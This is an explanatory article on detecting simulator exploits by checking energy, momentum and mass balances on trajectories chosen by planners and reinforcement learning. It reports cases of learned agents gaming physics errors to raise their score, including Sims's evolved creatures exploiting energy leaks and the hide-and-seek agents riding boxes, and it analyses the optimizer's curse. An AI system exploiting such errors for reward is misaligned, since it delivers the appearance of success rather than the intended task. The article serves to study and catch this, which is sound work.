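# Checking conservation laws and physical invariants on optimizer-selected trajectories

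## Why the trajectories an optimizer picks need their own check

A physics simulator is a program that takes a system's current state (where each part is and how fast it moves) and an action, such as a motor torque, and computes the state a moment later. Engineers use simulators to design robots and their controllers without breaking hardware. In much of this work, a search program chooses the motion by trying many in the simulator and returning the one with the highest score. It tends to return motions for which the simulator is wrong in a way that raises the score, such as a gait that gains energy without a source. One way to catch this is to test whether energy, momentum and mass add up in the returned motions, as they must for any real system.

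### What a simulator computes

A simulation advances in small time steps, often a thousandth of a second each. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual chapter on the inner workings of a physics engine common in robotics research, sets out what happens in one step. From the joint angles the engine works out where every body is and which bodies touch. It adds up the forces it can compute directly, such as gravity, springs and motors. Then the contact solver, the part of the engine that computes the forces between touching bodies, finds forces that keep a foot from sinking through the floor and that resist sliding. The result has to satisfy Newton's second law, which for linked bodies reads

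M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here M is the inertia, a the acceleration, c the gravity and velocity-dependent terms, τ the applied forces (including motor forces), and f the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. The last stage is integration, which in its simplest form adds acceleration times the time step to the velocity, and velocity times the time step to the position.

Errors enter at several of these stages. Rigid contact with friction leads to an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so engines approximate. MuJoCo lets bodies press slightly into each other, which its developers defend as closer to how real materials behave. Integration also adds errors. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, a guide to another engine, lists missed collisions among the effects of a large time step, because a fast body can pass through another between steps. A ball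 moving at 10 metres per second travels one centimetre in a thousandth of a second but almost 17 centimetres in a sixtieth, enough to pass through a thin wall.

A learned simulator, or world model, replaces the equations with a neural network. Its developers record many real or simulated transitions (state, action, next state) and train the network to predict the next state. To simulate a longer run, they feed each prediction back in as the next input, and the resulting trajectory is called a rollout. (A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and forces in one simulated run, from either kind of simulator.) Instead of positions, many recent world models predict the output of an image encoder, which is a list of numbers that summarizes a camera picture. Unless the designers build a conservation law into the network, nothing in it ensures that its predictions conserve energy.

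### How the motion gets chosen

"Optimizer" can mean anything that selects trajectories for a high score. A planner searches anew for each situation. One common kind simulates a batch of random action sequences, keeps the few that score best, draws new sequences close to those, and repeats. Other planners use the gradient of the score to adjust each action in the direction that raises the score. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the rest. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function from states to actions, by shifting it toward actions that earned more reward, sometimes over millions of simulated steps.

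These methods differ considerably in efficiency, but they all select trajectories using a score computed from the simulator's output. An exploit is behaviour that scores well because the simulator or the score is wrong, and that would score lower in the intended real task.

### The selection effect

A plan's score is its true value, meaning what the same actions would earn in reality, plus the simulator's error on that plan. Because the optimizer maximizes the sum, it can select a plan for its high true value or for an error that raises its score, and both usually contribute.

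Suppose 1,000 plans have exactly the same true value, and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Each plan's score is right on average, but the plan with the top score is the one with the largest error. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the top score overstates the plan's value by that much on average, even though the simulator has no built-in bias. (The chance that all 1,000 errors fall below some value v is F(v) to the power 1,000, where F(v) is the chance that a single error does. The 3.2 is the mean of that distribution.)

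The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for smaller numbers of options, 0.85 standard deviations for three and 1.54 for ten, and gives a short proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The top-scoring plan, W, scores at least as high as the truly best plan, B, and W's true value is at most B's. W's score therefore exceeds W's true value by at least as much as B's score exceeds B's true value. B's error averages zero because B wasn't selected for its score.

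The overstatement is largest when all the options have equal true values. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.22, because the best option now usually scores highest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for options of varying quality, in which the overstatement is multiplied by the square root of the share of score variance that is error. If the 1,000 plans vary in true value as much as the simulator errs, that share is one half, and the winner's score is still 2.3 standard deviations too high. The winner is also about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average plan. But optimization tends to bring back the worst case, because once the early rounds have weeded out the poor plans, the survivors have similar true values and errors decide among them.

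Real simulator errors are neither independent nor normally distributed. Similar plans share much of their error, and this positive correlation weakens the effect, because an error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change the ranking. From the arithmetic alone, I think the shape of the distribution matters more, and it strengthens the effect.

A simulator can be nearly right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 plans get exactly the right score and one gets ten extra points, because a foot wedged at a certain angle makes the contact solver compute too large a force. The average error is only a hundredth of a point, and an engineer who tests 20 plans at random has a 98% chance of missing the flaw. But the optimizer will return the flawed plan unless a correctly scored plan is actually ten points better.

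### Accurate on typical motion, wrong on the chosen one

A simulator can pass its tests and still mislead because the tests sample typical motion and the optimizer doesn't. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of the same problem in choosing treatments. The model is accurate and calibrated on past data, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts split their sample properly. Yet the treatment the model ranks highest delivers none of the predicted benefit, because optimizing moves the choice into a region where the model is much less accurate.

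Learned simulators are especially vulnerable to an optimizer exploiting their errors, since their accuracy depends on what was in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how a planner that adjusts actions solely to improve its objective pushes the network into states that were rare or absent in training, where prediction errors accumulate over the rollout. But a plan can also exploit errors without moving far from the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the search concentrates on action sequences where the prediction error improves the plan's score, even if such errors are rare in the data.

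In the experiments in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), longer planning with the standard planner made the world model more confident but the plan worse. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The planner had kept the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, as it was designed to do.

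More powerful search doesn't always widen the gap between predicted and actual return. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the two for several planners. All of them overestimated their return by about 2 points. At the shortest planning horizon, the overestimates ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19, and the gradient-based planner had the smallest. At longer horizons it had the largest, by a small margin. Much of the shared overestimate probably has little to do with selection, since the value estimate in these planners is designed to lean toward high outcomes. How far an optimizer exploits a simulator should be measured for each combination of the two.

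The warning is much older for hand-written physics. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together, scoring them on swimming, walking and jumping. A run had a population of about 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tried more than ten thousand creatures. Sims wrote that the physics had to be reasonably accurate because any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". In *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue that many learned robot policies produce high-frequency jitter for a similar reason, because the network exploits integration errors instead of learning smooth motion.

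Mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem. A proof that a controller never lets a car collide is about equations that model the car. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that such a proof implies safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats discrepancies between model and machine as inevitable and proposes a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the machine runs and switches to a fallback controller when they disagree. If an optimizer chose the controller, the model has to be adequate on the trajectories that this controller produces, because accuracy on other trajectories doesn't make the proof apply to these.

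### Training the simulator against an adversary

One response is to train the simulator for the use it will get. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, replace the usual goal of low average prediction error with a game. One player picks a simulator and the other picks a policy π. The payoff is the gap

|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|

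between the return that π earns in the real environment and the return it earns in the simulator. The policy player tries to make the gap as large as possible, and the simulator player tries to keep the largest gap small.

The two goals can favour different simulators. Dann, Mansour and Mohri imagine an environment with a noisy television screen in the background, and a model too small to capture everything in it. Training for average accuracy can use up the model's capacity on the screen and distort the motion that matters. In the game, the screen is irrelevant because no policy's return depends on it.

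To find the adversarial policy, the paper defines a second reinforcement-learning problem in the real environment, in which a policy earns reward wherever the simulator's one-step prediction is wrong. It proves that the worst gap is at most γL times the best return in this second problem, where γ is the discount on future reward and L limits how sharply predicted value changes between nearby states. This bound can be loose, because a policy can collect a lot of prediction error that has no bearing on the task.

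Their guarantees for a given data set also require coverage, meaning that no policy visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the data do, for some fixed κ. This condition limits the gap between typical and chosen motion. If the adversary reaches states that the data leave out, the guarantees no longer hold.

In experiments on five simulated systems, from a pendulum to a running half-cheetah, the training data included little from difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. The method cut prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A tester who looked only at the average would have picked the wrong simulator. On four control tasks, policies trained only in the method's learned simulators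 came close to the best possible return, while the baseline failed on three.

But the "real" environment in that further test was MuJoCo. The result shows that a learned simulator can match MuJoCo on the trajectories that matter, but a policy that exploits an error in MuJoCo itself would still pass the test. The method also used a million steps in the environment treated as real, which is a lot for a physical robot.

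### What an audit is

An audit checks the logged trajectory using only the states, actions and forces that the simulator has already recorded, so it needs no real-world run. An engineer can use it to show that no robot could have done what the log contains, but not to find out what the real robot would have done.

The calculation tests invariants, relations that every physically possible trajectory of the system must satisfy. Some invariants involve a conserved quantity, one that stays constant, such as the total energy of an isolated system without friction. Robots are not isolated, so a balance law is more useful, in which energy changes only through work done on the system and heat it loses. Suppose a robot's motors do 12 joules of work during a jump, no other outside force does any, and the robot's mechanical energy rises by 15 joules. The unexplained 3 joules are the residual. Whether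 that is a lot depends on the numerical floor, the residual that step size and rounding alone produce on ordinary trajectories in the same simulator. If the floor is 0.02 joules, the jump deserves a close look.

The check also depends on where its masses, lengths and force laws come from. A self-check uses the simulator's own values. If the simulated leg weighs two kilograms and the real one three, a motion can pass the self-check perfectly and still be impossible for the real robot. A reference check uses independently established values, such as the leg's mass measured on a scale.

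## What physical law requires of a trajectory

Before computing a residual, an engineer must decide which relation should hold and for which part of the simulated world. Many of the useful relations for robots are balance laws, but others also constrain a run.

### Kinds of invariant

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the logged states, one per time step. A state constraint is a relation, g(s) = 0 or g(s) ≥ 0, that every physically possible state satisfies, so an engineer can test it on a single line of the log. If a rigid link of length L joins two points in a plane, then

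(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² = L²

at every instant, whatever the motors do. The gap between a foot and the floor can't be negative, or in MuJoCo, which lets bodies press into each other a little, can't be more than slightly negative. Many simulators report a joint angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and the squares of those two numbers have to add up to one.

The rule that velocity equals the rate of change of position also involves no masses or forces, but testing it takes two consecutive lines of the log. A trajectory breaks this rule when a body teleports, for example when the engine lifts a sunken foot back above the floor by editing its position but not its velocity.

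A state constraint can also fail because of how the simulator writes its log. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, tested Reacher, a standard simulated arm with two joints. The joint angles and link lengths determine where the fingertip is, but the logged fingertip position was off by about six parts in a billion. The simulator logged the angles from the end of the time step but the fingertip position from an intermediate stage within it. Adding one call to recompute positions reduced the discrepancy to rounding error. The original error was too small to affect any score, but a larger one with the same cause could be mistaken for a violation of physical law.

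These checks require access to the simulator's states. Physics engines provide it, but Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *From Generation to Simulation* that only 6 of 163 papers that build world models offer a way to query objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs.

A conserved quantity Q satisfies Q(s_t) = Q(s₀) at every step of the run, but the conservation law doesn't determine the starting value. A frictionless pendulum has more energy when released from higher up, and that energy stays constant as it swings.

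The balance law for a robot's energy has an exact form. With joint velocities q̇, motor torques u and joint damping D, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael give it as

dE/dt = uᵀq̇ − q̇ᵀDq̇

Here uᵀq̇ is the power the motors deliver, and q̇ᵀDq̇ is the rate at which damping turns kinetic energy into heat. With the motors off and no damping, the right side is zero and energy stays constant.

Often the log doesn't record how much heat friction produced, and then nobody can close the balance. A one-sided law still applies, because the direction of the flow is certain even when its size isn't. Friction at a sliding contact opposes the relative motion of the two surfaces, so the two bodies together can only lose mechanical energy to it. For a robot on a fixed floor with no other source of energy, this gives

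E(end) − E(start) ≤ work done by the motors

Contact forces obey inequalities too. A dry floor can push a foot up but can't pull it down, and in the usual model friction never exceeds a fixed multiple of that push.

One-sided laws are easy to misapply when checking one body at a time. When a one-kilogram parcel lands on a conveyor belt moving at 2 metres per second, friction speeds it up and gives it 2 joules of kinetic energy. The belt does 4 joules of work and the other 2 become heat, so no law is violated. Elastic contact needs similar care, because a rubber ball regains speed while it is still touching the floor, using energy it stored as it flattened. The law is that the ball can't leave the floor with more energy than it had on arrival, unless something else did work on it.

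These inequalities are also weaker tests than a balance. Suppose the motors do 12 joules of work, friction dissipates 8, and a bug in the contact solver adds 5. The robot's energy rises by 9 joules when it should have risen by 4, but the trajectory still passes because 9 is less than 12. An optimizer could keep exploiting the bug as long as friction dissipates at least as much energy as the bug adds.

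### Noether's theorem

An engineer can identify quantities that stay constant from a system's symmetries. Suppose moving an entire experiment a metre to the east doesn't change its behaviour. Noether (1918) proved in *Invariant Variation Problems* that every symmetry of this kind has a corresponding conserved quantity, which here is momentum in the east–west direction. If the experiment behaves the same whenever it starts, its energy stays constant. If it behaves the same at any angle of rotation about an axis, its angular momentum about that axis stays constant.

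Noether's theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian, which for an ordinary mechanical system is kinetic energy minus potential energy. A symmetry meets the theorem's conditions if it leaves the Lagrangian unchanged and is continuous, meaning that it can be of any size, as shifts and rotations can but mirror reflections can't.

The mechanism is easiest to see for a projectile, an example in Utah State University's *Symmetries and Conservation Laws* (2016). With x for the horizontal position, y for the height and dots for rates of change, the Lagrangian is

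L = ½m(ẋ² + ẏ²) − mgy

and the equation of motion for x is

d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x

The position x doesn't appear in L because a sideways shift changes nothing. So ∂L/∂x is zero, and the horizontal momentum ∂L/∂ẋ = mẋ is constant. The height does appear, so the vertical momentum changes at the rate −mg. L depends on time only through the motion, so the total energy is constant. In three dimensions, rotation about a vertical axis leaves the direction of gravity unchanged, so angular momentum about that axis is conserved. Angular momentum about a horizontal axis isn't guaranteed to be conserved, because rotation about that axis changes the direction of gravity.

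Friction doesn't come from a potential energy, and the policy sets a motor's torque, so neither fits into the Lagrangian. Noether handled such forces in a footnote by adding outside terms to the equations of motion. A quantity that was conserved without these terms then changes at a rate equal to a sum over them. That sum is the outside force for a shift in space, and force times velocity, or power, for a shift in time. If the outside forces are the motor torques u and the damping −Dq̇, the power is uᵀq̇ − q̇ᵀDq̇, which is the energy balance above. Balance laws are therefore just as strict as conservation laws, provided that the log contains every outside force.

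The theorem also helps explain why simulated energy tends to drift. A simulator that advances in fixed time steps doesn't have continuous symmetry in time, so it isn't guaranteed to conserve energy exactly. Fixed time steps don't break the symmetry under shifts in space, so an engine that stores each body's velocity separately and applies forces in equal and opposite pairs conserves total momentum to within rounding error, even with coarse steps. An engine that works in joint angles isn't guaranteed to conserve momentum this closely.

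### What survives gravity, contact and motors

The table applies these results to a robot made of linked bodies, ignoring air resistance. With the motors off, it assumes frictionless joints.

| Situation | Energy | Horizontal momentum | Vertical momentum | Angular momentum about the centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the air, motors off | constant | constant | changes at the rate −mg | constant |
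| In the air, motors on | changes by motor work, less joint friction | constant | changes at the rate −mg | constant |
| On level, frictionless ice, motors on | as above, less impact losses | constant | changes with gravity and the push of the ice | only the vertical component is constant |
| On ordinary level ground, motors on | as above, less losses from sliding | changes with friction from the ground | changes with gravity and the push of the ground | changes with the contact forces |

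Flight gives the cleanest test. A motor mounted on the robot twists two neighbouring links in opposite directions, so it can't change the robot's total momentum. If a simulated robot changes course in mid-air without touching anything, its motors can't be the cause. The robot can still turn around in the air, as a falling cat does, because moving its limbs in the right order changes its orientation while its angular momentum stays at zero, so a check that flagged every mid-air turn would be wrong.

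A legged robot gets its forward momentum from the ground and its energy from its own motors. When a foot grips without slipping, friction pushes the robot forward, but the point of contact doesn't move, so friction does no work.

For the same reason, a robot's momentum can change while the total momentum of the robot and the ground stays constant. The Utah State notes apply this reasoning to the Earth and the Sun. Each pulls on the other, so their individual momenta change, but their potential energy depends only on the distance between them. Shifting both by the same amount leaves that energy unchanged, so by Noether's theorem their total momentum is constant.

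When a robot jumps, the ground absorbs as much momentum as the robot gains but almost no energy. A 50-kilogram robot that leaves the ground at 3 metres per second gains 150 newton-seconds of upward momentum, and its feet give the Earth the same amount downward (ignoring gravity during the push). The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so its velocity changes by 2.5 × 10⁻²³ metres per second. The robot gains 225 joules of kinetic energy, and the Earth gains about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

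In most simulators the ground is a fixed surface with no mass or velocity, so the momentum it absorbs doesn't appear in the log. An engineer can't check that the total momentum of the robot and the ground stays constant. The practical alternative is to treat the robot alone as the system and count the momentum that gravity and the contact forces transfer to it.

### Why a search for constraints misses energy

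An engineer can also use a program to search logged data for invariants. The results depend on whether it searches for relations that hold at every state or for quantities that stay constant along each run.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried this on Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. Six numbers describe its state: a cosine and a sine for each of the two angles, and two angular velocities. Their method forms all 84 products of these numbers with up to three factors, counting the constant 1. Each logged state becomes a row of a table, with one column per product. The method then looks for fixed weights that make the weighted sum of the columns zero in every row.

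On states pooled from many runs, this search finds cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 = 0 for both angles, but it doesn't find the energy. With the motor off and no friction, a run that starts with 3 joules satisfies E − 3 = 0 throughout, while one that starts with 7 joules satisfies E − 7 = 0, so no single formula is zero on both.

To fix this, the program replaces each product with its change from one step to the next. The constant drops out, so the change in energy is zero in every row, whatever energy each run started with. A motor changes the energy, so if the system has one, the table needs extra columns for the power it delivers.

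If a polynomial g is zero on every state, then so is g times any polynomial, such as an angular velocity. Sums of such polynomials are also zero on every state, so the set of them is an ideal. Conserved quantities form a subalgebra, because their sums and products are also conserved. If the energy E is constant along a run, then so is E² or any other polynomial in E, but E times an angular velocity isn't.

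This matters for an audit because the two sets allow different comparisons. An ideal has a standard list of generators, its reduced Gröbner basis, and two simulators satisfy the same polynomial state constraints exactly when their lists are identical. Conserved quantities have no finite standard list in general. If E is constant, so is 5E + 2, so a program that recovers an energy function from data can only determine it up to scale and zero point. The program must also discard redundant quantities such as E², which it identifies by checking whether their gradients are parallel to E's.

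A search for quantities that never change also finds trivial ones. Multiplying the two identities for the angles by 1 or by any of the six variables gives fourteen expressions that are zero at every state. In the Acrobot data, the search could not find the energy until the program removed these expressions. The direction it then found matched the true energy to four decimal places.

Passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing the other. In Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's experiments, faults in the integration method or the step size, which can make the energy drift, left the ideal of state constraints intact. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that move by pushing off the ground, the search found nothing among products of low degree. That result is correct, because the robots' energy and momentum change with every footfall, but it means that an engineer has to write down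 the balances for legged robots from mechanics.

### Water that never moves

Drawing the boundary around the robot works well when the body left out of the model is the ground, because the real ground barely moves. How to treat a fluid is less obvious. For his swimming creatures, Karl Sims turned off gravity and applied a drag force to every exposed surface. The force opposed the component of the surface's velocity perpendicular to the surface, and its size was kAv, where k is a constant, A is the surface's area and v is the magnitude of that component. The simulated water never moved.

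Suppose a flipper of 0.1 square metres sweeps backward at 2 metres per second with k = 100 in metric units. Drag pushes it forward with a force of 20 newtons, so after half a second the creature has gained 10 newton-seconds of forward momentum, ignoring drag on the rest of the body. In a real pool, the water would gain the same amount of backward momentum. In the simulation, nothing does, so the total logged momentum changes with each stroke. Momentum does balance if the check treats the creature alone as the system and drag as an external force.

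Here, it is more useful to check the creature alone than the creature and the water together. The simulation simplifies the physics by leaving out the water's momentum for every swimmer, so a check that included the water would flag them all without distinguishing between them.

Energy gives a sharper test. The power of the drag on a surface is −kAv², which is −40 watts in this example and can never be positive, so drag can push a creature forward but can't give it energy. If a swimmer's mechanical energy rises by more than the work its simulated muscles did, the engine has an error.

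These checks don't test whether the drag law is good enough. The simulation treats the water as still at every stroke, but a real flipper would often move through water that the previous stroke had set in motion. A gait that depends on still water may therefore work badly in a pool even though it satisfies both balances.

### A force without a reaction

Whether a conservation check finds a violation in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment depends on where the system boundary is drawn. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams against each other in MuJoCo. Seekers earned reward for keeping a hider in view, and hiders for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in over ramps, and in response the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the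 edge of the play area.

The researchers expected that to be the last stage, but after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before they started building.

The original paper explains how this was possible. An agent is a sphere that moves by applying a horizontal force to itself and a torque about the vertical axis. It can also grab the nearest object, which binds the two together. The engine applies the force whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so if an agent stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

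A person standing on a crate can't do this, except by jerking it along against the friction of the floor, because their feet can push their body forward only by pushing the crate backward. In the simulation, the force on the agent had no such counterpart. The simulation obeyed Newton's second law, since the agent and the box accelerated just as the force required, but it violated the third law, under which every force comes with an equal and opposite force on another body.

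Suppose a 50-kilogram agent on a 30-kilogram box pushes itself with a force of 160 newtons for two seconds, while friction from the floor opposes the box's motion with 80 newtons. The pair gains 160 newton-seconds of momentum. If an engineer counts the agent's push as an external force, it contributes 320 newton-seconds and friction removes 160, which matches the gain. The energy totals also match, because the push accounts for the work done, so an audit set up this way shows no violation.

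If the engineer instead counts only forces exerted by another body, the full 320 newton-seconds have no source. The floor is the only outside body touching the pair, and it took momentum away.

But this stricter audit would also reject every step the agents take on the floor, because they use the same force for ordinary running. There the force is a harmless stand-in for legs, since a real floor could supply that push through friction. The engineer needs a rule that lets the force act without a visible reaction only while the agent rests on the floor, and only up to the limit of friction there. If the agent rests on a box, an equal and opposite force must act on the box. Under this rule, running within the friction limit passes and box riding fails.

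In a post about the project, OpenAI noted that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine. Box riding seems to exploit the environment, because MuJoCo correctly computed the effect of a force that the designers had defined too permissively. No balance alone would have been enough to find that definition. Someone also had to check which body takes the reaction to each force that crosses the boundary.

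### Mass and volume

For mass the boundary is usually easy to draw, because it follows the walls of a tank or pipe. As University of Illinois' *Symmetry Principles and Conservation Laws* puts it, mass that has disappeared from one point must turn up somewhere else. For a tank that holds a mass m of liquid, the balance is

dm/dt = inflow − outflow

with both flows in kilograms per second.

Suppose an optimizer controls a simulated tank in a chemical plant and scores points for liquid delivered. The tank starts with 200 kilograms, receives 2 kilograms per second and delivers 2.5. It is empty after 400 seconds, and from then on a real tank could deliver only the 2 kilograms per second it receives. A faulty simulator might stop the level from going below zero without reducing the outflow. After another 200 seconds, the simulated tank would have delivered 100 kilograms more than its initial contents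 and inflow combined.

The mass in the tank is zero or more on every line of the log, so the state constraint holds. But over the 600 seconds, 1,200 kilograms came in and 1,500 went out, so the tank should have lost 300 kilograms, and it lost only 200. The simulator kept the mass from going negative by violating the mass balance, and an optimizer can raise that score by keeping the tank empty.

Many plant models track volume instead of mass. That works for a single liquid at a steady temperature, but volume isn't conserved in general. Half a litre of water and half a litre of ethanol make only about 0.96 litres when mixed, although the masses add up exactly. Liquids also expand when they get warmer. A volume residual of a few per cent can therefore be physically correct, and an engineer should convert to mass before concluding that the simulator is wrong.

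Chemical reactions add another complication, since the amount of each substance changes even in a sealed vessel. Four grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen become 36 grams of water, while the number of molecules falls by a third. What stays constant, besides the total mass, is the number of atoms of each element. In a sealed vessel of fixed volume this gives one equation per element,

Σ νᵢcᵢ = N

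where cᵢ is the concentration of substance i, νᵢ is the number of atoms of the element in one of its molecules, and N is the total concentration of those atoms. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael list such equations among the constraints that hold on every state. That is correct if every run starts with the same N. If operators fill the vessel differently each time, the total behaves as energy does, constant along each run and different between runs, and a search over pooled states will miss it.

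## How to compute an energy, momentum or mass balance from a log

The formulas for the balance laws are short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which entries to include and reading their values at the right time in the log.

### The energy balance

The kinetic energy of an articulated robot is

T = ½ q̇ᵀ M(q) q̇

where q̇ lists the joint velocities and M is the mass matrix, the same inertia M as in the equation of motion. It depends on the joint angles q because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. For a single sliding mass the formula reduces to ½mv². The potential energy V is the sum, over all links, of mass times g times the height of the link's centre of mass, plus the energy in any springs. The mechanical energy is E = T + V.

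Robotics libraries can compute both kinetic and potential energy. Pinocchio sums the potential energy of each body. Its kinetic energy calculation includes one term per link and one per joint for the armature, the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor. The armature term is easy to forget and can be large. With a 100:1 gearbox, the rotor turns 100 times as fast as the joint, so its inertia is multiplied by 10,000 in the kinetic energy computed from joint speed.

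From step 0 to step n, the energy residual is

R = Eₙ − E₀ − W_motor − W_other + Q

The motor work W_motor is the sum over all steps of torque times joint speed times step duration. W_other is the work of any other legitimate source, such as a moving conveyor belt, and Q is the energy lost to friction and damping, entered as a positive number. A positive R is energy without a source, and a negative R is an unexplained loss, which can also help an optimizer, for instance when a robot with weak brakes has to stop quickly.

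*Beyond Geometric Closure* (Gu and Yan, 2026) applies a balance of this form to the predicted motion of crank-driven linkages. It leaves out the forces that hold the joints together, because an ideal joint does no work.

Contact forces are harder to leave out of the energy balance. Energy that a sliding foot loses to friction belongs in Q. A fixed floor can return the energy it stored while the foot was pressing into it, but no more. If the contact solver does more positive work on the foot than this, the excess doesn't belong under W_other, because the balance would then close and hide the fault.

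Some engineering software keeps such entries. *Statement of energy balance*, a page of the manual for the simulation program Abaqus, lists ten terms whose total should stay constant, generally to within 1%. One is the work done by contact penalties, the artificial forces that push overlapping bodies apart. A balance that includes all the terms tests whether the program moved the bodies as its own forces required. The total can stay constant even while the penalties add energy to a robot, because their work is counted in the balance.

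Both are worth computing. If the full ledger closes and R is large, one of the logged forces supplied the extra energy. If neither closes, something changed the state without a logged force, such as a correction that moved a sunken foot straight back to the surface.

### Momentum and mass

The linear momentum p is the sum of mass times velocity over all links. Its residual is

R_p = pₙ − p₀ − Σ (F_contact + F_other + m g) Δt

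where m is the robot's total mass, g points downward and Δt is the time step. This is a vector equation, so it gives one test for each direction in space. For the angular momentum L about the centre of mass,

R_L = Lₙ − L₀ − Σ [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_c) × Fᵢ] Δt

Here xᵢ is the point where the outside force Fᵢ acts, and x_c is the centre of mass. Any pure outside torque goes into the same sum. Gravity adds nothing to the sum because it acts at x_c. L must include each link's own spin as well as its motion around the centre of mass. Neither formula includes motors mounted between two links.

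The momentum balance can reveal errors that the energy balance misses. Power is force times speed, so, as Gu and Yan point out, it is zero for a body at rest even when the forces on it don't cancel. If a five-kilogram robot hangs motionless in mid-air for a tenth of a second, its energy balances perfectly, but its momentum stays at zero when gravity should have given it 4.9 newton-seconds downward.

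Logs often omit contact forces. *FoLaSim* (2026), a test of how well learned models follow mechanical law, handles this by checking whether any admissible contact force could account for the change in momentum. This leaves only motion that no contact can explain, for example when an object has nothing under it. The paper uses generalized momentum, M(q)q̇, which has one component per joint coordinate. Roboticists use the same balance to detect collisions on real robot arms. It needs velocities but not accelerations, and it treats an impact as a single impulse, which is convenient because acceleration during an impact is very large and lasts only a step or two.

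For mass the residual is

R_m = mₙ − m₀ − Σ (inflow − outflow) Δt

For the tank that ran empty, R_m is −200 + 300 = 100 kilograms. The log should record how much liquid crossed the boundary during each step, not just the valve setting at the start. If a valve passing 2 kilograms per second closes halfway through a ten-second logging interval, calculating the flow from the initial setting gives 20 kilograms instead of the actual 10.

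### What the log must contain

An engineer can rarely reconstruct these entries from a video or a list of actions. The table gives the main ones with their MuJoCo names.

| What to record at every physics step | Field in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Positions, velocities and internal states of the motors | qpos, qvel, act |
| Forces the motors applied | qfrc_actuator |
| Springs, damping and fluid drag | qfrc_passive |
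| Forces a user or script applied directly | qfrc_applied, xfrc_applied |
| Contact and other constraint forces, with the matrix that converts them to joint forces | efc_force, efc_J |
| Resets and warnings | the warning log |

The motor entry has to be the applied torque, not the commanded one. In Gu and Yan's experiments, a controller multiplies the difference between commanded and actual crank speed by 2 and caps the result at 5 newton-metres. If the crank is at rest and the commanded speed is 5 radians per second, the formula gives 10 newton-metres, but the crank receives 5. Other motors take a target angle as their command instead of a torque, and simulated muscles respond with a delay.

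The engineer should compute the power of passive forces from the log instead of assuming that these forces remove energy. MuJoCo's built-in damping normally removes energy, but a user can choose coefficients that make it add energy, and the model compiler doesn't reject them. Users can also add their own forces to the field that stores passive forces.

External forces can go unnoticed. MuJoCo stores them in fields that the engine never clears, so a force that a script sets once keeps acting until the script removes it. *Simulation*, the manual chapter on running the engine, mentions that the viewer uses one of these fields when someone drags a body with the mouse. A script can also set a body's pose directly, for instance to replay motion capture data. If such a body pushes the robot, the work it does belongs in W_other.

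MuJoCo automatically resets the simulation to its default state and issues a warning when a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. In the log, the robot jumps back to its initial pose. No balance can hold across this jump, so the engineer should split the trajectory there, audit each piece separately and report the number of resets.

### Errors the auditor can introduce

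Perhaps the easiest mistake is mixing quantities from different moments. When MuJoCo's step function returns, joint positions and velocities are new, but everything derived from them, including contact forces, body positions and the engine's own energy figures, still belongs to the previous state. This caused the tiny fingertip error in Reacher. If a five-kilogram robot is moving upward at 2 metres per second, combining its new kinetic energy with its old potential energy makes the total wrong by about 0.1 joules at a step of one millisecond. Recomputing the derived quantities before logging them, or shifting those columns by one row, fixes the mismatch.

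Another mistake is to sum the work at the wrong end of the step. Let a constant force F act on a mass m for one step, so that its speed rises from v to v′ = v + FΔt/m. The gain in kinetic energy is

½m(v′² − v²) = F · ½(v + v′) · Δt

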